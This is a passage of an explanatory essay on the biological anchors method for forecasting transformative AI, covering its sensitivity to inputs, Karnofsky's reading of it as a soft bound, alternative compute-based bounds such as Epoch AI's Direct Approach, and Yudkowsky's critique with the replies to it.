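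Changing only one of the three projections in the worked example, the rate at which the compute requirement falls, can move the date by eight years. If the requirement halves every 16 months, a project can afford the 10³⁴ FLOP run in 2039. If it halves every 3.5 years, the slow end of the range that Hadshar gives for Cotra's algorithm forecast, the date is 2047. The example leaves out this uncertainty by using fixed values, and the eight-year difference doesn't include any uncertainty about the size of the brain or the length of the horizon.

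Allowing for this uncertainty would tend to raise the probability of early dates and lower the probability that a transformative model becomes affordable by 2100. The effect on early dates is smaller because different growth rates need time to produce a large gap. Even so, over the ten years to 2030, a halving time of 16 months instead of 2.5 years gives about one extra order of magnitude, which adds roughly 5 percentage points to the original 8%.

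Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for these inputs could have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial one. Cotra published a spreadsheet that lets readers change each value, but they have to decide which changes are plausible.

### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute provided a larger test of these inputs. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. Some questions closely matched inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. Hadshar, working with the institute, put their median answers into the model and kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement.

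| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar comes from her 2022 update and is nearly ten times higher than her 2020 projection for the same year. She had realised that the V100 chip was already out of date when she used it, that large companies pay a third to a half of the public rental price, and that training runs had begun to reach about half of a chip's top speed.

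The superforecasters' inputs give much later dates:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows combine the favourable and unfavourable ends, respectively, of the forecasters' 90% ranges. The experts' answers produced similar results, except that their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's figure.

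Spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. If spending starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Cotra projects close to her cap of $500 billion for that year. She worked backwards from what a company could pay if it expected to build a transformative model, whereas many of the tournament's forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Their method gives little weight to the case that matters most in the model, in which AI becomes valuable enough to justify far larger budgets. According to Hadshar, a training run had already cost more by 2023 than the superforecasters' median for 2024.

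Some other differences come from the wording of the questions. The forecasters estimated the retail price of chips, without the discounts that large companies get, and their answers on algorithms concerned image classification, which Cotra expected to improve faster than general abilities. When Hadshar slowed their rate of algorithmic progress to allow for this, the results hardly changed. The answers also varied in quality. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used outdated hardware prices.

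Even so, the exercise shows how much the median depends on economic and technical trends. Cotra found that giving all the anchors equal weight barely moved it, while the superforecasters' inputs moved it by about 40 years with the biological anchors unchanged. With those inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters' own median estimate was 3.75% when the institute asked them directly.

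## What does it mean to bound the date instead of pinpointing it?

The median moves by 40 years when forecasters change the economic inputs, so it is a poor guide to the most likely year. Karnofsky argued in his 2021 essay on bounding that Cotra's calculation is better used to work out what probabilities someone could defend for a given date. He wrote the essay mainly for sceptics and agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He didn't think his interpretation was new, and he believed Cotra mostly agreed with him.

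Karnofsky contrasts the method with climate models. As he understands them, climate modellers make a best guess at each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combine the guesses into one prediction. The result may be uncertain, but it includes everything they expect to matter. Cotra's calculation omits factors such as the difficulty of collecting training data and the possibility of a breakthrough that makes a giant training run unnecessary. Karnofsky thinks factors like these are almost certain to be significant, so the calculation can't identify the most likely year even if every input is right. Wider error bars on the inputs wouldn't solve this, because they would still cover only the factors in the model.

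### Three dates and their ranges

Karnofsky gave a judgement for each of three dates, along with the probabilities he could imagine a reasonable person defending.

| Date | His judgement about transformative AI | His probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Plausible, but not a good default expectation | At least 10% | 10% to 40–50% |
| 2060 | He would be at least mildly surprised if it had not arrived | 50% | 25% to 75% |
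| 2100 | He would be significantly surprised if it had not arrived | Two in three | One in three to 80–90% |

On most topics, when Karnofsky is "mildly surprised" that something hasn't happened, he means that he gave it a 60% to 65% chance. For transformative AI, he lowers the figure to about 50%, because he thinks the person predicting it carries a significant though not overwhelming burden of proof. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which responds to Yudkowsky's criticism, he wrote that he and Cotra both adjust their estimates in this way, though he does so more than she does.

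A commenter on the reply pointed out that the burden of proof may be reversed when deciding what to do. Someone estimating a date can reasonably ask for more evidence from the person who predicts an upheaval. But if the upheaval might come early, waiting is risky, and the person who advises waiting may need to give the stronger argument. This matters because Karnofsky wanted the bounds to help decide how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history. Still, an adjustment of 10 to 15 percentage points is small compared with a range from 25% to 75%.

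The ends of the ranges are even less formal. Karnofsky chose them by imagining someone with a more extreme view and asking how that person could have reached it. He would be sympathetic to someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 25% because 40 years didn't seem long enough. But he would wonder how someone with a lower estimate could be so doubtful when compute should be plentiful by then, or how someone above 75% could be so confident about an event 40 years away. The ranges therefore show which views he found hard to understand and, unlike confidence intervals, have no statistical meaning.

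In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky presents his probabilities as an overall conclusion from several lines of research, not only Cotra's report. A survey of AI researchers implied about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, although differently worded questions produced much later dates. One extrapolation of economic history implied that growth would become explosive between 2043 and 2065. Another study, on "semi-informative priors", considered only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI without success and how much they had invested. Its central estimates for the same three years were 8%, 13% and 20%.

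All three of those last figures are below Karnofsky's ranges. His lower limits make sense only if you think the compute forecast adds a good deal to what the history of the field suggests. Many careful forecasters evidently disagreed, since the superforecasters' 3.75% for 2070 is below the 25% he considered the lowest defensible figure for 2060.

### The argument for 2060

Karnofsky's argument for 2060 has three premises:

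- By then, developers will be able to afford the largest training runs that anyone could plausibly need.
- Once compute is abundant, money and talent will move to whatever else is holding AI back.
- Forty years is long enough to overcome many of those obstacles.

The largest runs he has in mind are those of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, which has a median of 10³⁸ FLOP. At the constant growth rates used earlier to date each anchor, such a run becomes affordable in about 2058. Cotra's full model assumes slower growth.

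Cotra's own probabilities are also less reassuring than Karnofsky's phrase "swimming in compute" suggests. Her 50% for 2052 and 78% for 2100 imply around a 60% chance that developers can afford to train a transformative model by 2060, and roughly a 40% chance that they can't. Much of that 40% comes from the evolution anchor and the possibility that every anchor is too low. Karnofsky's premise is still reasonable for someone who thinks such high compute requirements are far-fetched.

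Yudkowsky objects that the training run might not work at any price. Karnofsky's reply quotes him as suspecting that a brain-sized version of GPT, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, the cost of the run would not help predict when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky didn't think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he considered something fairly close to it a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. He called this assumption "tentative and probably true". METR's measurements since GPT-4 are evidence against an early plateau, though developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

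The second premise is Karnofsky's expectation that if algorithms or training methods become the new bottleneck, people will have strong incentives to fix them and several decades to do it. Data is the hardest test of this premise. A commenter on the reply to Yudkowsky argued that researchers had been lucky with language models, because people had already written a vast amount of text and predicting the next word was an obvious way to use it. Nobody knew what data or training environments would teach a model to do a scientist's work, and without them, extra compute might not be useful.

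Another commenter replied that companies can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 trained professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to collect data and build environments. The first commenter thought data only seemed easy to buy because of a selection effect, since the datasets companies had bought so far, such as translated sentences and labelled videos, were the ones that were easy to make. Both points are fair. A company with enough money can probably get many people to work on the problem, but they may not know what data to collect.

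Karnofsky compares the 40 years to the time since Apple released the Apple IIe, an early home computer, which was about as long. But AI research began in 1956 and hadn't produced transformative AI in the 65 years before he wrote. Based on that history, the study of semi-informative priors gives only a 13% probability by 2060, even allowing for rapid growth in investment. The passage of time therefore supports the argument much less than the abundance of compute does.

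The premises also fit together imperfectly. If the long-horizon run becomes affordable in 2058, developers will have only two years, rather than 40, to experiment at that scale before 2060. They will have had longer to work with smaller runs, and if a medium-horizon model is enough, it becomes affordable around 2046. But some problems may show up only in the largest models. The argument is strongest if developers can solve most of the problems before they can afford the final run.

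It helps to separate the part that Cotra calculated from the part that Karnofsky judged. Let P(Y) be the probability that a transformative model is affordable by year Y. Let s be the chance that transformative AI has arrived by then if the model is affordable, and c the chance that it has arrived by a cheaper route if the model is not. Then

Pr[transformative AI by Y] = P(Y) × s + (1 − P(Y)) × c.

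If P(2060) is 60%, an s of 70% and a c of 20% give Karnofsky's estimate of 50%. An s of 40% and a c close to zero give his lower limit of 25%, and an s of 90% and a c of 50% give 74%, almost his upper limit. The report supplies only P(Y), and his range covers quite different opinions about s and c.

For 2100, he relies on the same argument with more time and compute. Eighty years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote, and he says 2100 is too far off for him to tell a reasonable-seeming story about it. He also expects the evolution anchor to be affordable by then. That is slightly too optimistic on Cotra's figures, but his estimate doesn't depend on it. If P(2100) is 78%, an s of 80% and a c of 20% give two in three.

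### Why there is no earliest date

If a known way of building transformative AI would work but needs a lot of compute, the date when that compute becomes available limits how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. It doesn't limit how early, because somebody might first find a method that needs less compute. The upper bound is soft, because the known method might fail or take longer than expected.

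The formula shows the same asymmetry. Someone who knows nothing about routes that need less compute can set c to zero and still conclude that the probability is at least P(Y) × s. To cap the probability, they need an upper limit on c, which Cotra's calculation doesn't provide.

By 2036, P(Y) is 18%. With that figure, the probability of transformative AI can exceed 50% only if c is above 39%, even if an affordable model is certain to succeed. Karnofsky's ceiling of about 50% is thus mostly a judgement that cheaper routes probably won't succeed so soon, and that Cotra hasn't badly underrated the anchors with low requirements. He gives three reasons for it:

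- If long-horizon training turns out to be important, it is hard to see how developers could afford enough compute by 2036.
- Even with enough compute, 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments.
- A completely different approach to AI, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could avoid giant training runs altogether, but he sees no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

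Only the first of these comes from the biological anchors, and it applies only if long horizons matter. The others are informal judgements about the pace of research. He also observes that every argument he has heard for transformative AI by 2036 needs several uncertain things to go right. This is a good reason to be cautious about any one of those arguments, but a weaker reason to be cautious about all of them together, since only one has to succeed.

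Karnofsky acknowledged this limitation in his reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that the report gives no positive argument to change the mind of someone who expects transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors. His own case against short timelines was mostly that nobody had made a strong argument for them and that the burden of proof was on those who held them. He found the report more useful for moving people away from the common intuition that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored.

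Karnofsky's lower limit of 10% for 2036 also needs support from outside the model. If P(2036) is 18% and there is an even chance that everything else is ready, the big-model route contributes only 9%. Cotra also thought her model overstated the chances of near-term dates. Karnofsky makes up the difference with a possible feedback loop, in which profitable AI products attract investment, the investment speeds up improvements in algorithms and hardware, and those improvements make more products profitable. He also mentions AI researchers who think the giant training runs are unnecessary and that Cotra's low anchors deserve more weight.

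People using the same framework gave probabilities well above his ceiling. Karnofsky knew several whose own interpretations of the report gave medians of 15 years or less, which means a probability of at least 50% by about 2036. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* describes a version of the model with inputs that its author found more plausible and that gave earlier dates than Cotra's. By December 2023, the author's median had moved to 2030 or earlier. The structure of Cotra's model allows results like this.

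### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky was not entirely consistent in how he presented the report. His summary for lay readers called it the best available "best guess estimate" method for forecasting transformative AI, and told them they could roughly treat the curves on Cotra's main graph as the probability of transformative AI by each year. He thought the report was more likely too conservative than too aggressive, but his preference for caution brought his own best guesses close to its results. He wrote the essay on bounding as a follow-up for people who remained sceptical.

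Cotra also used the model for central estimates. She published a median and told Filan that it was the output she was most confident in. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that the model gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, both close to her overall view at the time, after considering other approaches. In the draft, as quoted in Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, she recommends reading the probabilities as a "rough central estimate" and not as particularly conservative or aggressive.

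The bounding argument also seems to have been in the report from the start. In a section on other paths to transformative AI, Cotra reasoned that by the time one route becomes affordable, somebody may well have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. She applied this even to approaches unrelated to modern machine learning. She wrote that if her cost estimate for the big-model route was right, her probabilities should be too low. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that this was the case. She also stated that the model does not directly estimate the probability of transformative AI.

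Cotra made a similar point in her interview with Filan. He suggested that forecasters could extrapolate from what AI had achieved so far, and she replied that people disagree too much about how to measure this. She had heard one argument that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and would need a thousand years to finish, and another that it had solved vision, hearing, language and movement and would need only a few years to combine them. Using compute as the measure made her doubt both extremes. She described her uncertainty as ranging from about 10 to 80 years, rather than from one to 1,000.

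These two readings are largely compatible. The big-model route alone gives a date that is probably too late, but Cotra also adjusted her forecast later to account for obstacles outside the model and for the burden of proof. She guessed that the errors roughly cancel near the median, so she could trust the median most and still think of the model as a soft upper bound.

However, the median depends on that guess, unlike the bound. Karnofsky's reading fairly describes what the calculation can support. It describes less accurately how he and Cotra had presented the results, and readers who took 2050 as the forecast had good reason to.

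Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away, in line with "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always expect strong AI in about 30 years. He suggested that an adjustable model had reproduced a familiar number. Karnofsky answered that the analysis didn't lead automatically to 30 years, since his own median was 40 years away and others had used it to get 15 years or less. He also doubted that past forecasts followed the rule closely. The spread of dates is a reasonable defence against the charge that the model was built to produce one date, but it also confirms that the model does little to pinpoint the most likely one.

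### Other ways to set a bound

#### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, approaches the question from the other side. Instead of asking how much compute transformative AI needs, he asks what researchers could build if they had a huge amount. He imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, along with their memory and data connections. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in reality, such as AlphaStar, could then use 10³⁵. He describes five things that researchers might do with 2020's ideas:

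- They could train a brain-sized game-playing model on 30,000 video games, as well as on text, images and conversations with billions of people.
- They could train a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, organise many copies of it into a kind of bureaucracy, and select the versions that worked best.
- They could simulate evolution. This would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's evolution anchor, but they could start with large-brained land animals and reward them for solving puzzles.
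- They could design rockets, molecules and other technology by automatically testing huge numbers of variations in detailed simulations.
- They could run simulated brains, with connections based partly on a scan and partly on plausible guesses, and search for versions that learn. At 10²⁵ FLOP for each simulated year, they could try 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 in this scenario. He would have said 99% if he hadn't allowed for his own possible errors and other people's disagreement. Since 10³⁵ FLOP is roughly the median of Cotra's distribution, her answer would be about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050, other things being equal.

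Only one of the five projects in the thought experiment has to succeed. If each had an independent 37% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 90%. But the projects' chances aren't independent. If present-day training methods can't produce some essential ability at any scale, the first two could both fail, and the others would have to find that ability through an enormous blind search. Nobody has experience with anything near 10³⁵ FLOP, so the 90% estimate depends heavily on imagination.

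A commenter on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* thought the change of question was valuable in itself. Forecasters who start with one technology and estimate the resources it needs can miss easier ways to get the same result with those resources. Kokotajlo's question makes those alternatives more obvious, which addresses one of the main omissions in Cotra's calculation. The answer is still a bound on the compute needed, so it gives no earliest date either. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, 10³⁵ FLOP becomes affordable in about 2047.

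#### Matching nature's efficiency

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) keeps the comparison with biology but drops most of the rest of the model. It needs two assumptions: compute will be the main bottleneck, and AI companies won't be much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If both are true, human-level AI should be possible by the time developers have as much compute as nature used, or earlier.

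The essay drops the neural network and genome anchors so that its argument doesn't depend on current deep learning methods. It also leaves out algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model counts separately. Companies that suddenly received far more compute than they were used to would probably waste much of it, but companies that reached the same amount over 20 years would have learned to use it. The essay assumes this gradual growth, which already accounts for how efficient companies will be by then, so adding algorithmic progress would count those gains twice. Cotra told the essay's author that this approach was reasonable.

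Instead of a probability for each year, the essay sets out scenarios for spending and hardware. In the more generous spending scenario, the largest training run eventually costs $100 billion. If compute becomes a million times cheaper than in 2020, as in Cotra's projection, that buys

10¹¹ dollars × 10²³ FLOP per dollar = 10³⁴ FLOP.

This covers most of the essay's range for a search as long as recent human history, but not the range for one as long as the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, which starts at 10³⁵ FLOP. If prices instead kept falling at their recent rate until 2100, the same money would buy about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, which covers nearly all of the range for *Homo sapiens* but not the range for the evolution of mammals. The computation in one human lifetime was already affordable when the essay appeared. The bound is therefore easy to follow but very wide, and depends almost entirely on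 whether developers can match nature's efficiency.

#### A bound without biology

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed the Direct Approach, which doesn't use biology. They objected that Cotra's requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude and that her model doesn't predict intermediate abilities, which makes it hard to test. Their method starts from the idea that a model must be at least as competent as human experts if nobody can tell its work from theirs. A model can also be that competent without imitating people, as a program can be superb at Go while playing unlike a person. Perfect imitation is therefore harder than necessary, so the compute it takes is an upper bound on the compute needed to match human experts.

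A model's "k-performance" is the amount of output that a judge needs, on average, to reliably distinguish the model from an expert. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games finish well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

For language models, they can connect this measure to training. A model's loss is its average surprise at each token of real text. Some surprise is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law separates this part, E, from the rest:

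L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments (α is not the α in Cotra's formula). The excess, L − E, measures how far the model's text differs from human text. It is also the average amount of evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% confident needs about

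1.76 ÷ (L − E) tokens.

Real judges miss many clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens an ideal judge would need by a "slowdown factor". With the constants in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.23, so an ideal judge would need about eight tokens to identify its writing. With Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53, a human expert would need about 400.

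Epoch AI considered the ability to write scientific papers indistinguishable from real research a strong candidate for a transformative ability. A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Making a model convincing over ten times as much text takes about three million times as much compute, because the excess loss falls slowly as training grows. On these central values, a model that could pass for a scientist for a whole paper would need roughly 10³¹ FLOP.

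However, the slowdown factor is very uncertain. Epoch AI polled its staff and arrived at a central 70% interval of about 10 to 290. A 29-fold difference in the slowdown changes the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude, so this guess alone spreads the result over about half the range that Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's model. But researchers could measure the factor by asking people to identify machine-written text, whereas no comparable experiment would show which biological anchor is right.

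The scaling law also comes from general internet text, and scientific work might follow a different one. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes the method's output as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold and on the method's other assumptions.

When Epoch AI turned this bound into dates, it made an adjustment much like Cotra's. Its researchers believed the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if the same kind of model remained dominant. They therefore moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. They reduced the distance in orders of magnitude to five-sevenths of what it had been, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the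 adjusted requirements gave a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. Epoch AI warned that these figures were not its researchers' overall views.

That is more than Karnofsky's ceiling for 2036, even though it is for a date six years earlier, and it depends on a scaling factor that nobody measured. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's projections of investment and algorithmic progress with those from the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the model still implied transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the forecasters had given that outcome less than a 20% chance, so they would very likely have rejected the model's assumptions.

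## What does the method assume about how transformative AI will be built?

Cotra's calculation describes a scenario in which a developer builds transformative AI by training a single giant model by trial and error, and the main question is when somebody can pay for the compute. Karnofsky thinks transformative AI almost certainly won't be built this way. He writes that the method "acts as if" it will be, and as if compute were the only major obstacle, which he also doubts. He still relies on the calculation because it is useful to know when an expensive route becomes affordable, even if nobody takes it.

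Much of the argument about the report comes from confusing what the calculation treats as true with what the people who use it believe.

### Karnofsky's guess at the real path

Karnofsky expects transformative AI to develop gradually, without a decisive training run. Narrow systems first prove valuable at a few tasks, as had already begun to happen with speech recognition, translation and search. Their success attracts money and attention and brings AI into more workplaces, where companies can collect data on how people use it and learn what prevents it from doing more. The systems slowly take on broader parts of the work, helped by new designs and training methods as well as larger training runs. Eventually some combination of them automates enough scientific and technological work to transform the economy.

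This path could be quicker than Cotra's, since several modest models working together might do the job of one enormous model. It could also be slower, because companies need time to collect the data. Karnofsky agrees with the objection that no company will train a brain-sized model on year-long tasks by brute force.

### Which assumptions matter for which use

A median date depends on more assumptions than a bound does, and often on stronger versions of them.

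| Assumption | Does a point estimate depend on it? | Does a bound depend on it? | Effect on the date if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will train one giant model by trial and error | Yes | No | Earlier, if they find a cheaper route |
| Such training would produce a transformative model | Yes | Yes | Later, unless another route works |
| Compute is the main obstacle, so data and training environments will be ready in time | Yes | In part: money and time must be able to solve the other problems | Later |
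| Engineers need about as much computation as the anchors suggest | Yes | In part: they must not need much more | Earlier if they need less, later if they need more |
| Algorithms improve gradually from their 2020 level | Yes | In part: they must improve at least that fast | Earlier after a breakthrough, later if progress stalls |
| Spending and hardware follow the projected trends | Yes | In part: they must not fall far behind | Earlier or later |
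| Factors outside the model roughly cancel out | Yes | No | Earlier or later |
| The finished system will resemble a brain | No | No | None |

The calculation doesn't include the assumption in the last row, although the name "biological anchors" may suggest it. The method uses biology to estimate an amount of computation, not to choose a design. Cotra's central model is an ordinary neural network that resembles a brain mainly in size.

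Cotra did not claim that data would be easy to get, and she gave a shortage of datasets as one reason for thinking the model too optimistic about the near term. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes the passage where she says this.

A bound can do without most of the strong assumptions, but not without the claim that the giant training run would work.

### Do engineers use computation as nature does?

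Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). The essay is a largely imaginary dialogue in which he debates a series of forecasters between 1988 and 2020. The last is a character called OpenPhil, whose lines Yudkowsky wrote. Karnofsky replied three weeks later that most of the criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra's report doesn't make.

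Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that brains, evolution and AI developers use computation too differently for the comparison to be informative. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Anyone who knows how neurons and chips consume energy can see that this comparison is useless. He thinks the comparison of computation is just as useless, and that forecasters take it seriously only because they don't know how brains or future AI systems turn computation into thought.

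Karnofsky answered that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if power had the properties that computation has. AI performance would have to improve systematically as systems used more power. The best systems would have to have shown insect-like abilities when they used roughly as much power as an insect, and to be approaching the brain's power use just as they began to succeed at tasks like vision. There would also have to be no better measure available. He added that scientists are more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware.

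This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison carries no information, because two quantities can be related even if nobody understands the mechanism. The evidence for the relationship is fairly weak, though. For example, the comparison between AI models and honeybees depends heavily on which abilities one compares.

Carl Shulman gave a more historical defence in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The compute used in AI research has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to it has grown by only a few. Shulman thought a forecast should include compute, labour and time, but that compute deserved the most attention because it had changed the most. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that research labour adds to knowledge every year, so algorithms can keep improving even if the number of researchers stays constant.

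Yudkowsky was willing to say which way a biological estimate errs. He was confident that engineers could in principle build a mind as capable as a human one with less computation than the brain uses. He had two main reasons:

- A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in the same time. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true, so some tasks that are expensive for neurons should be cheap for chips.
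- Evolution hasn't perfected the brain. By his figures, its computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and the biological "software" for general intelligence is much newer than neurons are.

Karnofsky took Yudkowsky to expect AI software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. He wouldn't bet on that for a system built in the next few decades. Both could be right, since such a design could be possible without anyone finding it by 2050. Yudkowsky's argument is also a stronger objection to a median date than to an upper bound, because if engineers need less computation than nature did, the median is too late but the bound still holds.

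A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that even the bound requires some link between evolution and human research. The two follow different paths through the space of possible designs, so the length of one path may have no bearing on the length of the other. Someone defending the report replied that this difference doesn't refute the guess that human researchers will need no more compute than evolution did. It doesn't support the guess either. The best support is that engineers can plan ahead and copy what works, which natural selection can't do. Christiano's comparisons weigh against the guess, because the human products in them were typically less efficient than their natural counterparts.

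### Would a cheaper approach arrive first?

Yudkowsky's second objection is that developers will find a better method long before they can afford the brute-force one. Researchers look for shortcuts, and knowledge of how to build AI rarely disappears, so the cheapest known method should keep getting cheaper. He thought three decades was enough time for major changes of approach in such a busy field.

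Yudkowsky uses the Netflix Prize, a competition begun in 2006 to predict how people would rate films, as an example of how much an approach can change. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models of about half a dozen kinds. A modern researcher might train one larger model instead. According to Yudkowsky, nobody then had a standard way to get much better results by adding much more compute, because wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work. A forecaster in 2006 could have expected better methods but couldn't have known that they would involve deep networks and huge training runs.

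Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that developers would switch to a different approach rather than make the one she modelled more efficient. Applied to the past, her assumption seemed to him to imply that someone with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that reached professional level at Go, by using 8 to 16 times as much compute, which he thought was absurd.

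One commenter illustrated the problem with figures from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have made the same win well over 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But software becomes far more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs can barely reach it however much compute they use.

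The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the target. Cotra's measured rates measure how quickly the compute needed to repeat something researchers can already do falls, but not how quickly an impossible task becomes possible. She recognised this difference and treated breakthroughs separately from steady improvement.

Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested how a trend could stay steady even as methods change. Extra compute improves each algorithm up to a point, after which the gains become small, and new algorithms raise that point. Kosoy replied that this still doesn't justify the neural network anchors. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before they reach the size of a brain, the compute they would need at that size is irrelevant, and the method that replaces them may need a completely different amount.

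Karnofsky agreed that a dramatically new approach was possible but thought Yudkowsky was too confident that one would arrive by 2040. Deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a leading contender for much of the field's history. He suspected that approaches had changed more often before 2012 because researchers were making less progress with them. That is a reason to expect fewer changes while deep learning keeps working, but it doesn't help predict how long that will be.

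Cotra's report does not depend on deep learning in the way Yudkowsky suggested, because it allows for any kind of route that needs less compute. Its estimate is a soft upper bound, which gives reason to expect an earlier breakthrough.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. Near the end of the dialogue, the OpenPhil character argues that if the giant training run would work, Cotra's dates are a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky can reasonably call them too late. If it might not work, the dates aren't a bound, but he also can't call them predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He concludes that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing. His belief that its dates are too late comes from his own view of AI.

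The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether a brain-sized model similar to GPT would work at all. Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky gave much evidence on this, and Karnofsky noted that the essay was mostly about other things.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky also argued that forecasts of this type had a history of failure. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky writes that the hardware arrived in 2008 but human-level AI didn't. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation performed by evolution, which Moravec had left out, and got about 10⁴³ operations. Yudkowsky considered that figure absurdly high at the time. He saw Cotra's report as another attempt to repair the same mistake by choosing a different biological quantity.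 He also counted his own forecast among the failures. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control.

Karnofsky didn't think the comparison with Moravec was embarrassing. He took Moravec's forecast to be 2010 to 2020 and compared it with the common assumption that such AI was too remote to think about. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, Karnofsky's median, Moravec will have been too early but right to expect it within a few generations. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec's 1988 forecast will look very good.

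This defence is generous, because Moravec's range ended 32 years after he wrote, while an arrival in 2060 would come 72 years after. The defence also depends on the views Karnofsky and Yudkowsky held in 2021 being roughly right, so it can't independently support the method.

Moravec may not have made the failed prediction. Christiano commented on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that attributing it to him was probably a misreading. In the passage Christiano quoted, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for a human-like machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to be powerful enough by 2030. Christiano took the forecast for AI itself to be somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars. Another commenter skimmed the book and thought Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

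Even if every earlier forecast failed, those failures would be only limited evidence against a bound, because their errors ran in opposite directions. Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which makes a forecast too early, while the evolution estimate ignored better search methods, which makes it too late. Yudkowsky was also less critical of the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky called this a more "serious and sensible" way of putting an estimate, and Karnofsky stated his own bounds in much the same way.

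### Can a bound be too loose to matter?

Karnofsky thought it reasonable to reject 10⁴³ operations as a median, but he didn't see how the figure could be irrelevant, since people ought to be able to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He suspected that whoever calculated the figure in 2006 had meant it as something like an upper bound.

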